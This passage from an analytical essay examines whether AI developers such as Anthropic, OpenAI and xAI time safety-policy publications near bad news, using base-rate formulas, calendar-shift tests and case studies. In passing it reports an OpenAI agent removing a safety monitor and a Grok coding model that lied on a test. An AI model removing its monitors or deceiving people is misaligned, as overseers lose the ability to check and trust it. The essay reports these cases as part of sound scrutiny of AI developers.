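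Commercial motives are also possible. Angelo cites a podcast interview in which Amodei spoke of "commercial pressure", although the company's chief scientist said the changes were made more for safety than for competition. A skeptic can doubt the safety explanation without relying on the date.

### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later, the company announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The essay also proposed principles for AI legislation. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the settings a model learns in training. Anthropic said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied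 with its progress by January.

Nolan described the announcement as coming amid mounting criticism, but did not accuse the company of timing it. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months. A few days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. The shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the company announced the delay.

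Amodei said that the decision was proactive and that no safety or security incident had prompted it. He added that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, and was moving more than 100 others. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that Amodei presented the essay as the second part of a September essay that had called for a slowdown in AI development. The September essay makes it unlikely that Anthropic took up the cause only after its shares began trading. It does not show when the company decided on the delay, or why it announced the decision on that Monday.

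The rise in the share price shows how investors reacted, not what Amodei expected, so it does not establish his motive. Postponing a product usually postpones its revenue, so he might reasonably have expected the price to fall. The shares had traded on only six days by then, too few to judge how unusual a 7% rise was. It is also unclear whom the announcement was meant to impress. An essay could win back safety researchers without affecting the share price, or appeal to investors without persuading the protesters.

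Nolan also mentioned rumors, from the weekend before the announcement, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were overblown. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

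The statement shows that the rumors had some basis, but it does not contradict Amodei, because finding a weakness during planned tests is not a safety or security incident in the usual sense. None of these sources links the discoveries to the training delay. Nolan reported the rumors directly after Amodei's denial, without suggesting that one explained the other. 吕 (2026) reports in *OpenAI与Anthropic就密码学领域最新进展发表联合声明*, written for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that the companies are not disclosing when they made the discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell whether the discoveries or the decision to delay training came first.

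According to the statement, the two companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The government had referred to the discoveries in its own announcement on 2 December. This explanation is more informative than most from developers because it concerns the date and officials could contradict it.

Developers know about events that the public does not, so anyone who compares their publications with the news can miss an important event or give too much weight to an irrelevant one. On 30 November, for example, an outsider listing recent events at Anthropic would have had only a disputed rumor about encryption.

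### xAI's publication of Grok's system prompts

In May 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published its model's system prompt in response to a scandal. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model in addition to what the user types. Because it contains rules for the model, publishing it counts as a policy publication.

According to an Associated Press account in Newsday (2025), an xAI employee changed the instructions for the company's chatbot, Grok, at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok then began answering questions about baseball and video games with comments on "white genocide" in South Africa. Late the following day, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had bypassed its review process. It said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. The company hoped this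 would "strengthen your trust in Grok as a truth-seeking AI".

xAI announced the publication of the prompts in the same post that explained the incident, and restoring trust was one of its stated aims, so there is no need to infer a motive from the dates. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that xAI had ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, but the prompts were still public within two days of the change. xAI could move that fast because the text already existed, whereas a developer that publishes a long new safety framework two days after a scandal must have written most of it beforehand. A short gap can therefore be good evidence that a scandal caused a developer to release existing text, but if the document is long and new, the same gap is good evidence that the scandal did not cause the developer to write it.

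xAI's openness about its reasons did not settle whether the publication was worth much. DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, was drafting an essay that recommended publishing system prompts when xAI announced that it would do so. She wrote that this could be positive, or could be "transparency theater" that would end quickly if it embarrassed Musk.

The step was also less of a change than it sounded, because users could already view Grok's system prompts, as Fortune (2025) had reported in February. Some users had found an instruction there to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed the instruction on an employee who had added it without asking for confirmation. In May, xAI added an official public copy of the prompts, which would let outsiders follow changes over time.

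The public copy soon proved incomplete. In July, Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI blamed a passage in the system prompt. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that the passage did not appear anywhere in the history of published prompts. He thought xAI's manual process for updating the public copy was inadequate and suggested automating it. The omission may have been careless or deliberate, but either way xAI had broken its promise to show the public every change. Critics learned more by checking whether xAI kept that promise than they could have learned from its timing.

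### What the cases share

The table compares the timing of the five publications and the reasons that the developers gave.

| Publication | Nearby event | Gap | Could the developer foresee the event? | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Reporter's question about a departure | Probably hours | It knew of the departure, but perhaps not that a reporter would ask | Lessons from testing and outside experts |
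| OpenAI's safeguards for teenagers | Senate hearing | Hours | Yes | Two weeks of wider consultation |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Hegseth's ultimatum | Same day | Unclear | Problems with the old policy; no link to the Pentagon |
| Anthropic's training delay | Start of share trading; criticism from safety researchers | 11 days after trading began | Yes | Better security and alignment; no incident |
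| xAI's system prompts | Unauthorized change to Grok | Less than two days | No | The incident itself |

In all four contested cases, the developer explained why it had written or decided something, but not why it chose that day to announce it. Critics and developers therefore often address different questions. A developer can truthfully say that it had been working on a document for months, and a critic can reply that the developer still chose the release date.

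The contested cases also have more than one event close to the publication date. A critic of the Preparedness Framework could cite the reporter's question, Candela's LinkedIn post, the *Financial Times* story or the release of GPT-4.1. If OpenAI had published on any other day that week, a critic could probably still have found a suspicious event nearby.

However, the cases share some features because of how they were selected. Each was included because a journalist or campaigner noticed a publication close to a damaging event, so we should expect the dates to be close. This is selection bias, in which the way cases are chosen distorts the conclusions drawn from them. A hospital that studied only patients who fell ill after taking a drug would not learn how many people took it and stayed well.

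The reported cases leave out publications that nobody found suspicious. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions before 3.0, and Anthropic (2026) issued version 3.1 on 2 April 2026, mainly to clarify two passages. Of these six versions, only 3.0 is among the reported cases. Version 2.2 is dated 14 May 2025, the day of the unauthorized change to Grok. The two dates match as closely as those of version 3.0 and Hegseth's ultimatum, but the Grok scandal involved a different company, so critics had no reason to suspect the timing.

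The reported cases cannot show how common the practice is, because journalists could have written the same articles whether it was absent, rare or common. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI developers issued 60 policy publications over several years and journalists questioned the timing of four. If the developers chose those four dates to limit damage, and no others, the rate would be 4 in 60, or about 7%. If all four were coincidences and no other dates were chosen to limit damage, it would be zero. If the developers chose all four dates to limit damage and also timed another 20 publications this way without anyone noticing, it would be 40%.

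The bias can make convenient timing seem more common than it is, because journalists cover striking coincidences even when they are innocent. It can also make such timing seem less common, because a developer that successfully buries an unwelcome change gets no coverage. The cases also come from only three companies, all of which journalists watch closely. A less prominent developer could time its publications just as carefully without anyone writing about it.

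Case reports can show what to investigate. In medicine, a few unusual patients may be the first sign that a drug has a side effect, but doctors then need to know how many people took the drug and how often the same illness occurs without it. Researchers studying AI developers similarly need a full list of policy publications, including those that attracted no suspicion, and an estimate of how many would fall close to bad news by chance.

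## How often publication would fall near bad news by chance

A developer that chose its publication dates at random would still publish some documents close to bad news. A short formula gives the expected share of such documents, called the base rate, based on how often bad news arrives and how close to it a publication date has to be to count.

### The formula

Suppose adverse events arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and the window is d days long. On any one day, the chance of an event is roughly λ/365, so the chance of a quiet day is about 1 − λ/365. A publication has no adverse event nearby only if all d days in its window are quiet. The chance of that is about (1 − λ/365) multiplied by itself d times, which is very close to exp(−λd/365), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The probability of at least one adverse event in the window is therefore:

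P = 1 − exp(−λd/365)

A window of seven days either side of publication is 15 days long, counting the day of publication. With 24 events a year, λd/365 is 24 × 15 ÷ 365, or 0.986. The probability that at least one event falls in the window by chance is therefore 1 − exp(−0.986), or about 63%.

The chance is 63%, even though the events happen only twice a month, because each one has 15 days on which a publication would count as close to it. The 24 events in a year would cover 360 days, or 99% of the year, if none of those days overlapped. Some do overlap, which reduces the share to 63%.

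| Window | 12 events a year | 24 events a year | 52 events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day (d = 1) | 3% | 6% | 13% |
| One day either side (d = 3) | 9% | 18% | 35% |
| Same day or previous seven days (d = 8) | 23% | 41% | 68% |
| Seven days either side (d = 15) | 39% | 63% | 88% |
| Fourteen days either side (d = 29) | 61% | 85% | 98% |

All three event rates are assumptions. They represent bad news about once a month, twice a month and once a week. The higher rates are plausible for a company that journalists watch closely. Between August and mid-September 2025, OpenAI faced a lawsuit, a state investigation, a federal inquiry and a Senate hearing over just one issue, the safety of young users.

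The choice of window should depend on what the critic alleges. A publication can only be reactive if the event came first, so a critic who alleges reactive publication should use the eight-day window, which gives a 41% probability of a match by chance at 24 events a year. The 15-day window suits a critic who would allege either reactive or pre-emptive publication, since events before or after the publication date would then count as matches.

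If each of five independent publications has a 63% chance of falling near an adverse event, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.373⁵, or 99%, so a critic who follows a developer through five publications is almost certain to find one that looks suspicious. Even all five would fall near adverse events by chance about 10% of the time (0.627⁵).

### Why striking matches are common

In *Methods for Studying Coincidences* (1989), the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller trace most coincidences that lack an obvious cause to four sources: a hidden cause, people's tendency to notice and remember some events more than others, their habit of counting near matches as exact, and the large number of events, some of which are bound to coincide. Only a hidden cause would support a critic's claim that an AI developer timed a publication to fall near bad news, and even that cause might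 be innocent.

Diaconis and Mosteller's law of truly large numbers holds that in a large enough sample, almost any outrageous thing is likely to happen. The CHANCE course, whose teaching materials are on Dartmouth College's website, has a unit on debunking the enormous odds that news reports often attach to surprising events.

The birthday problem is the standard example. According to *Persi Diaconis on coincidence* (2013), a blogger's notes on a lecture by Diaconis, a group needs about 1.2 × √C people for an even chance that two of them share one of C equally likely days. For 365 days, that is 23 people. Near matches need far fewer people. In a group of seven, the chance that two have birthdays within a week of each other is about 61%, because seven people form 21 pairs and any of them could match.

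Five publications and 24 adverse events in the same year make 120 pairs, and each pair has a 15 in 365 chance of falling within seven days of each other. A researcher should therefore expect about five such matches even if the developer ignores the news when choosing publication dates.

It is still reasonable to notice when a publication date falls close to bad news. *Coincidence Judgment in Causal Reasoning* argues that a feeling of coincidence is useful as a sign that an unknown cause may be at work. By that argument, a close date is a good reason to ask the developer when it set the date.

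### Sixteen version dates

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Model Spec have had more public revisions than most documents of their kind. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy in the changelog of version 3.4. The Model Spec dates come from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), four entries in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) and its announcement of the October 2026 version.

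| Date | Weekday | Document | Days since its previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Tuesday | Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 | First version |
| 8 May 2024 | Wednesday | Model Spec | First version |
| 15 October 2024 | Tuesday | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0 | 392 |
| 12 February 2025 | Wednesday | Model Spec | 280 |
| 31 March 2025 | Monday | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.1 | 167 |
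| 14 May 2025 | Wednesday | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | 44 |
| 12 September 2025 | Friday | Model Spec | 212 |
| 27 October 2025 | Monday | Model Spec | 45 |
| 18 December 2025 | Thursday | Model Spec | 52 |
| 24 February 2026 | Tuesday | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | 286 |
| 2 April 2026 | Thursday | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.1 | 37 |
| 29 April 2026 | Wednesday | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 | 27 |
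| 26 May 2026 | Tuesday | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3 | 27 |
| 8 July 2026 | Wednesday | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | 43 |
| 18 August 2026 | Tuesday | Model Spec | 243 |
| 29 October 2026 | Thursday | Model Spec | 72 |

This list may be missing some versions of the Model Spec, because OpenAI said in February 2025 that it would no longer write a blog post for every update. The gaps between versions may therefore be shorter than they look. Anthropic's dates are when each version took effect, which may not be when the public could first read it. On 24 March 2026, for example, Anthropic posted an updated policy on reporting violations that it had released internally in February.

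At least four of the sixteen dates fell within a week of an adverse event. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy came out near the change to Grok, a rival's scandal, and version 3.0 came out near Hegseth's ultimatum. The Model Spec update of 12 September 2025 fell near the Senate hearing on chatbots, and the update of 29 October 2026 fell near OpenAI's disclosure that an agent had removed a safety monitor.

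Four of the sixteen publication dates fell near bad news, which is no more than chance would produce. If each company had 24 adverse events a year, also an assumption, chance would put about ten of the dates within seven days of one. The comparison doesn't show that the developers avoided bad news either, because a systematic search would probably find more than four.

### Events and publications come in bursts

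The formula treats adverse events as independent, but one often leads to another. For example, a leak can prompt a lawsuit, which can lead to a hearing, while reporters look more closely at the company.

The average base rate is lower when events come in bursts. Suppose the 24 events come as eight bursts, each with one event a day for three days. A publication would count as close to a given burst on any of 17 days, so the probability falls from 63% to 1 − exp(−8 × 17/365), or about 31%. A critic could therefore fairly object that the simple formula makes coincidences look up to twice as common as they are.

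But that average covers both busy and quiet months, which differ greatly. In a quiet month, a match would be more surprising than the formula implies. Almost anything OpenAI published about its models in the first half of September 2025 would have fallen near an adverse event, so a match then is much less informative.

Publications cluster as well. Five of the nine versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect within 134 days in 2026, and OpenAI updated the Model Spec three times in the last four months of 2025. Versions published close together are likely to all fall near the same events or all miss them, so they aren't independent evidence. If five documents were published on the same day, the chance that all five would fall near an adverse event is 63%, compared with 10% if their dates were independent.

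The two kinds of burst may also share a cause. The launch of a new model, for example, could lead to both a revised policy and a wave of criticism.

### Choosing the window and the events afterwards

A more serious problem is that critics usually see the dates before deciding what counts as a match. A critic might be most impressed by a publication on the same day as a scandal, but would also write about one up to two weeks away. If there are 24 such events a year and the nearest is one day away, the critic may report that the chance of such a close match was only 18%. But the critic would have reported any event within 14 days, and the chance of finding one was 85%.

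The October 2026 Model Spec shows how much the choice of window matters. It came out exactly one week after OpenAI's disclosure about its agent, so it counts only if the window is at least seven days long. There is no principled reason to prefer seven days to six.

Critics can also find more matches by counting more kinds of event. Suppose a developer's own scandals, its rivals' scandals, lawsuits, hearings and staff departures each occur 12 times a year, which is an assumed rate. A critic who had committed to counting only the developer's own scandals would find one within seven days, before or after, of 39% of randomly dated publications. A critic willing to count any of the five kinds of event would find a match for 92%.

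Even a same-day match is less remarkable when a policy has many versions. If there are 24 adverse events a year, a single version has a 6% chance of coming out on the same day as one of them. For the nine versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chance of at least one such match is 45%.

A critic of version 3.0 could reasonably reply that events as big as Hegseth's ultimatum are much rarer than ordinary bad news. If Anthropic had only four such events a year, the chance that at least one of the nine versions would be published on the same day as one of them would be about 9%. But that calculation is only fair if the critic had decided how big an event must be to count before learning what happened on 24 February, and would not have written about a smaller one.

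Choosing events by date alone can also pick out the wrong publication. The Model Spec update of 12 September 2025 has one of the most suspicious dates of the sixteen. It came out on a Friday, in the week of the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry and four days before the Senate hearing. But OpenAI said its main changes concerned which instructions take priority and how agents should act in the world.

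The 27 October update was much closer in substance to the criticism. It extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, and added guidance against encouraging users to depend emotionally on the model. But it came about two months after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, so a researcher looking for responses within seven days of the lawsuit would miss it. A narrow window reduces coincidental matches, but it also excludes responses that take a developer more than a few days to write.

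The choice of documents is just as flexible. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy was a complete rewrite, whereas version 2.2 amended a footnote to exclude more kinds of insider from the threats covered by one security standard. Anthropic's page about the policy also has dated posts that are not new versions, including a 10 February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. A critic who counts every version and post has more chances to find a match than one who counts only versions 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. At a base rate of 63%, all three of those versions would fall near an adverse event by chance about a quarter of the time.

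### Comparing the real calendar with shifted ones

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by fixing the rules first and then letting the two calendars supply their own base rate. The test works as follows:

1. Write down which documents count as publications, and collect every date that meets the rule.
2. Write down what counts as an adverse event, for example any lawsuit, hearing or incident involving the developer that at least two named newspapers reported. Someone who has not seen the publication dates should compile the list.
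3. Fix the window and its direction.
4. Count how many publications have at least one event in their window. This is the real overlap.
5. Move the whole publication calendar forward by some number of days, keeping the gaps between publications the same. Dates that run past the end of the period go back to the beginning. Count the overlap again.
6. Repeat this for many different shifts, and find the proportion of calendars, including the real one, that overlap with events at least as much as the real one does.

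If that proportion is small, the match between publications and events is closer than chance would usually produce. The researcher moves all the publication dates together and leaves the event dates fixed, so bursts of publications stay intact. The test therefore doesn't need any assumption about λ or that events are independent.

In an invented example covering 100 days, a developer publishes on days 10, 14, 50 and 80, and adverse events happen on days 8, 48, 49 and 90. A publication overlaps with bad news if an adverse event happened on the same day or in the previous seven days. The publications on days 10 and 14 follow the event on day 8, and the one on day 50 follows the events on days 48 and 49, so the observed overlap is three out of four.

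With these events, 25 of the 100 days would count as a match. If the four publication dates were independent, at least three would match about 5% of the time. In the shift test, three publications match in seven of the 100 possible calendar positions, or 7%. The shift test's figure is higher because the publications on days 10 and 14 are four days apart and tend to match the same event.

Four of those seven positions are the real calendar and copies of it shifted by one or two days. Neighboring shifts give nearly the same answer, so a thousand shifts provide far fewer than a thousand separate comparisons. Over about 1,170 days, roughly the time from the first Responsible Scaling Policy to early December 2026, a 15-day window allows about 80 separate comparisons.

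Growth over time is a bigger problem. Anthropic issued more versions of its policy in 2026 than in the previous three years together, and critical news about AI developers has probably become more common too. If both are concentrated towards the end of the period, most shifts will move the busiest months of publication onto quieter months of news. The real publication dates will then overlap with bad news more than the shifted dates do, even if the developer ignored the news.

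The researcher can reduce this problem by using only small shifts, such as up to eight weeks in either direction. Shifting the calendar by whole weeks also keeps every document on its original weekday. But these limits leave only 17 positions, including the real one, so even if the real calendar had the greatest overlap, there would be a 1 in 17 chance, or about 6%, of that happening by luck.

Even a very small proportion would leave the motive open, since prompt correction of faults would produce the same surplus.

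### How little a few dates can prove

A result is usually called statistically significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. The table applies that standard to the nine versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, treating them as independent. The event rates are assumptions, as before.

| Assumed events a year | Window | Versions expected near an event by chance | Versions needed for significance |
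|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Seven days either side | 3.5 | 7 |
| 24 | Seven days either side | 5.6 | 9 |
| 52 | Seven days either side | 7.9 | Even 9 would not be enough |
| 24 | Same day or previous seven days | 3.7 | 7 |
| 24 | Same day | 0.6 | 3 |

With 24 adverse events a year, and a match defined as publication within seven days of one, eight matches out of nine would still be consistent with chance. With 52 events a year, all nine versions would match by chance about a third of the time, so no result could support the charge of strategic timing. These thresholds are also too lenient, because five of the versions were published too close together to be truly independent.

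Finding no surplus would be equally weak evidence that the developer is innocent. Suppose Anthropic had deliberately published two of the nine versions in the week after bad news and had dated the other seven without regard to events. With 24 events a year and the eight-day window, a significant result would require at least seven matches. Anthropic would have that many only about one time in ten, so the test would usually miss the two deliberate dates.

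If a developer timed about two in nine of its publications to fall near bad news, a researcher would need roughly 90 independent publication dates for an 80% chance of detecting it. The two documents together have sixteen. Adding more developers would help, but the researcher would need a separate list of adverse events for each one.

The same limit applies to weekdays. Only one of the sixteen dates was a Friday, while about three would be expected if developers chose evenly among the five working days. This is weak evidence that the two companies don't bury changes before the weekend, because chance would produce one Friday or none about 14% of the time. The one Friday, 12 September 2025, was also in the week of the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry.

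## Model launches, legal deadlines and summits as reasons for a date

A developer can publish near bad news more often than the base rate predicts even if nobody there was thinking about the news. When a company launches a model, its staff often have to finish the model's rules while outsiders start testing it and writing about its faults. The document and the criticism then appear in the same week, though neither caused the other. The launch is a confounder, a cause other than the suspected motive that could produce the same pattern of dates.

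### How a launch creates a false match

In an invented example, a developer launches something in 24 of 104 weeks. In those weeks, it is more likely than usual to publish policy documents and to receive bad press.

| | Launch weeks | Other weeks | All weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weeks | 24 | 80 | 104 |
| Weeks with bad news | 18 (75%) | 20 (25%) | 38 (37%) |
| Policy publications | 8 | 4 | 12 |
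| Publications in a week with bad news | 6 (75%) | 1 (25%) | 7 (58%) |

Only 37% of all weeks had bad news, but 58% of the publications came out in such a week. This difference disappears when launch weeks and other weeks are examined separately. Within each group, the share of publications that came out in a week with bad news is the same as the share of weeks that had bad news. The overall figures therefore don't show that the developer timed its publications to periods of trouble.

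Shifting the publication calendar by three weeks doesn't solve this problem, because it moves the documents away from the launches and so reduces their overlap with bad news. The researcher needs to compare launch weeks with other launch weeks.

A nearby launch can also be too convenient an excuse for a publication date. According to Gallagher, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode on 12 February 2026 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later. Anything Google published between 5 and 26 February was therefore within seven days of a launch. Dates alone don't show that a launch explains the timing, just as they don't show that a scandal does. The launch explanation is stronger if the document covers the new model, or if the developer regularly publishes such documents at launch.

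Developers also choose their launch dates, so a launch is not always an innocent explanation for a policy publication's date. A company might bring a launch forward to crowd out a damaging story, which would make the launch part of the strategy.

### The first Model Spec

OpenAI published the first Model Spec on 8 May 2024 and launched GPT-4o on 13 May. The next day, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced that he was leaving. Jan Leike, who co-led a team with him on controlling AI systems more capable than people, resigned within hours. On 17 May, Leike wrote publicly that safety had become a lower priority than products.

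The launch explains the Model Spec's date at least as well as a wish to distract from the conflict would. OpenAI may well have known by 8 May that Sutskever would leave, since he had helped to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, for a few days the previous November. But the launch may also explain when the two men left, because people often stay until a release is finished. In that case, the launch would have determined the dates of the Model Spec and both departures, and their closeness would not be evidence that OpenAI was trying to distract anyone.

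Adam Raine's parents, who are suing OpenAI over his suicide, use the same date to support a different accusation. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC in October 2025, alleges that OpenAI used the Model Spec to loosen its rules on self-harm so that people would spend more time with ChatGPT. It also alleges that GPT-4o was designed to keep users engaged and that the old rules interfered with that.

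The two charges need different evidence. The distraction charge holds only if OpenAI wanted people to read the Model Spec. The family's charge concerns the instructions the company gave its models, and it would be just as serious if OpenAI had kept those instructions secret. The five-day gap is consistent with both charges and with a company preparing its paperwork for a launch.

The wording of the rules is more informative. OpenAI's guidelines from July 2022 told ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The family reads this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the text is narrower, because a user can describe feeling suicidal without asking for such content. The May 2024 Model Spec told the model to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. It also said the model "should not change or quit the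 conversation".

*OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) quotes the lawyer Jay Edelson, who considers that instruction inconsistent with the instruction not to encourage or enable self-harm. The two are compatible in principle, since a good crisis counselor follows both. The harder question for OpenAI is whether GPT-4o could follow both over hundreds of messages.

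The family also gives two accounts of how the rules came about. In one, OpenAI rushed to launch before Google's Gemini, cut short its work on the Model Spec and ended up with contradictory instructions. In the other, it deliberately removed the refusal rule. Ostrovsky reports that the amendment changed the family's case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. Both accounts could be partly true, but the rules' closeness to the launch is better evidence of haste than of intent.

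The publication date also doesn't show when the models' behavior changed. The Model Spec often describes behavior that OpenAI is still aiming for, so GPT-4o may have started following the new rule before 8 May or some time after 13 May.

### The February 2025 revision and the Raine case

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 12 February 2025, 58 days before Adam Raine died. His family alleges this version weakened the rules again. It listed several kinds of disallowed content, such as copyrighted material, but put self-harm in a separate section on taking "extra care in risky situations". That section told the model to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm".

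In the complaint, the lawyers say OpenAI removed self-harm from its disallowed content. Ostrovsky describes the list as new, which would mean OpenAI left self-harm out rather than removing it. The revised document kept the sentence forbidding the model to encourage or enable self-harm. The lawyers quote that sentence and argue that it was ineffective, whereas *News Alert* (2025), a summary written from the family's side, says the prohibition was downgraded to a duty to take care.

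The family uses the revision's date mainly to argue about its effect. According to *News Alert*, Adam had a few dozen chats a day with ChatGPT in January, and 1.6% of them contained self-harm language. By April he had 300 a day, and 17% contained such language. The increase is alarming, but comparing one person before and after the revision cannot separate the effect of the new rules from that of his worsening condition or growing habit. According to the complaint, ChatGPT was also discussing suicide methods with him by January, so the February revision cannot have started those conversations, though it could have made them worse.

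OpenAI published a post called "Helping people when they need it most" on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines first sued the company. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) says the post outlined safeguards that OpenAI hoped to improve. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The family's lawyers argue that the company admitted this only because of the lawsuit, and that the timing "lays bare the company's true mindset".

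The lawsuit is a plausible reason for publishing the post that day. But some of the family's evidence that OpenAI had hidden the flaw comes from the safety report OpenAI released when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August. In that report, GPT-4o got a perfect score on one self-harm test when testers asked single questions, but 73.5% when they held longer conversations. OpenAI had therefore published a sign of the problem 19 days before the suit, though in a technical document that few parents would have read.

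In November 2025, OpenAI responded to the family by calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) adds that OpenAI blamed his misuse of the platform. These arguments concern the cause of his death, and their strength does not depend on why OpenAI rewrote its rules.

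The courts have not settled whether OpenAI is liable, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* still treated the question as open on 1 December 2026. On 3 February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped the Raine case with 11 others and paused them all until a judge took over the combined proceedings. OpenAI had supported the grouping, which the Raines opposed. By July, there were about two dozen such suits and lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

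New lawsuits also keep adding to the number of days with bad news. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 complaints against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October, eight of them from state attorneys general. The company published its latest Model Spec 15 days later.

### Changing a rule just before it applies

A model launch can explain the date of a policy change without making the timing innocent. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required protections called ASL-3 once the company could not rule out that a model had certain dangerous capabilities. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to "systems that process model weights". Eight days later, it launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections.

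Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected the next day that Anthropic had quietly lowered the standard at the last minute to meet it. Anthropic considered the change minor, but Greenblatt was less sure, because outsiders did not know how many employees had this access, and they might make up a large share of the technical staff. He added that criminal hackers often get in through an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop its own staff may not be able to stop hackers either.

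Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had briefly broken its own policy. He reasoned that it had little need to change the old security standard if it already met it. But he acknowledged that Anthropic might have met the standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, or that it might have found a gap in a late security review and covered it until the amendment. Anthropic might also have changed the policy before deciding that the model needed ASL-3. Greenblatt hoped this was not the case, since the decision would then have come at most eight days before the launch.

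Anthropic reasoned that model theft contributed little to the risks that ASL-3 addressed. It argued that amateurs seeking help with a weapon were unlikely to steal a model, and that a model able to do a junior researcher's work would be risky whether or not anyone stole it. Greenblatt replied that others might steal such a model for its commercial value, and that it could then spread widely. He also gave Anthropic credit for publishing and explaining its changes on a public page, and thought other companies' policies were mostly worse.

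A commenter defended last-minute changes in general, arguing that a company understands a risk better as the moment to act approaches, so even an unbiased company might sometimes find that its old standard was too strict. Greenblatt was fairly sympathetic, but replied that published policies are useful because outsiders can criticize them before they apply, and a change one week before launch leaves too little time for that. He wanted people to treat such changes as somewhat bad by default, unless the company had a satisfactory explanation. That is a sensible rule for companies to follow, but breaking it doesn't prove a motive.

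This case looks suspicious because the policy changed close to a launch. A researcher who excluded every publication near a launch would exclude it, even though the launch gave Anthropic a reason to loosen the rule. A researcher who compared the policy only with past bad news would also miss it, because the launch had not happened yet and was not bad news. The direction of changes may help reveal motive. If companies changed their rules only because they had better information, they should sometimes tighten them just before a launch. A long run of changes that only loosened the rules would be much harder to explain innocently.

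An xAI case from Gallagher shows why a policy's text matters more than the gap between its publication and a model launch. In August 2025, xAI published a safety framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. The timing looks much like Anthropic's, but xAI had published a strict rule and then exempted its own model.

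OpenAI changed no document when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, so a search for suspicious publication dates would have found nothing. The model was OpenAI's first with a "High" rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards might not appear to meet the Preparedness Framework's standard, but argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear.

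### Deadlines that other people set

Summits and laws are stronger explanations than launches because developers have little control over their timing. The companies that promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024 had until the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, to publish them. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in the first ten days of that February. Their promise nine months earlier is enough to explain the dates, even though a critic could probably find bad news about each company from the same time.

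The Seoul promise set a deadline only for safety frameworks and did not require a model specification, so the Paris summit does little to explain why OpenAI published its revised Model Spec the day after the summit ended.

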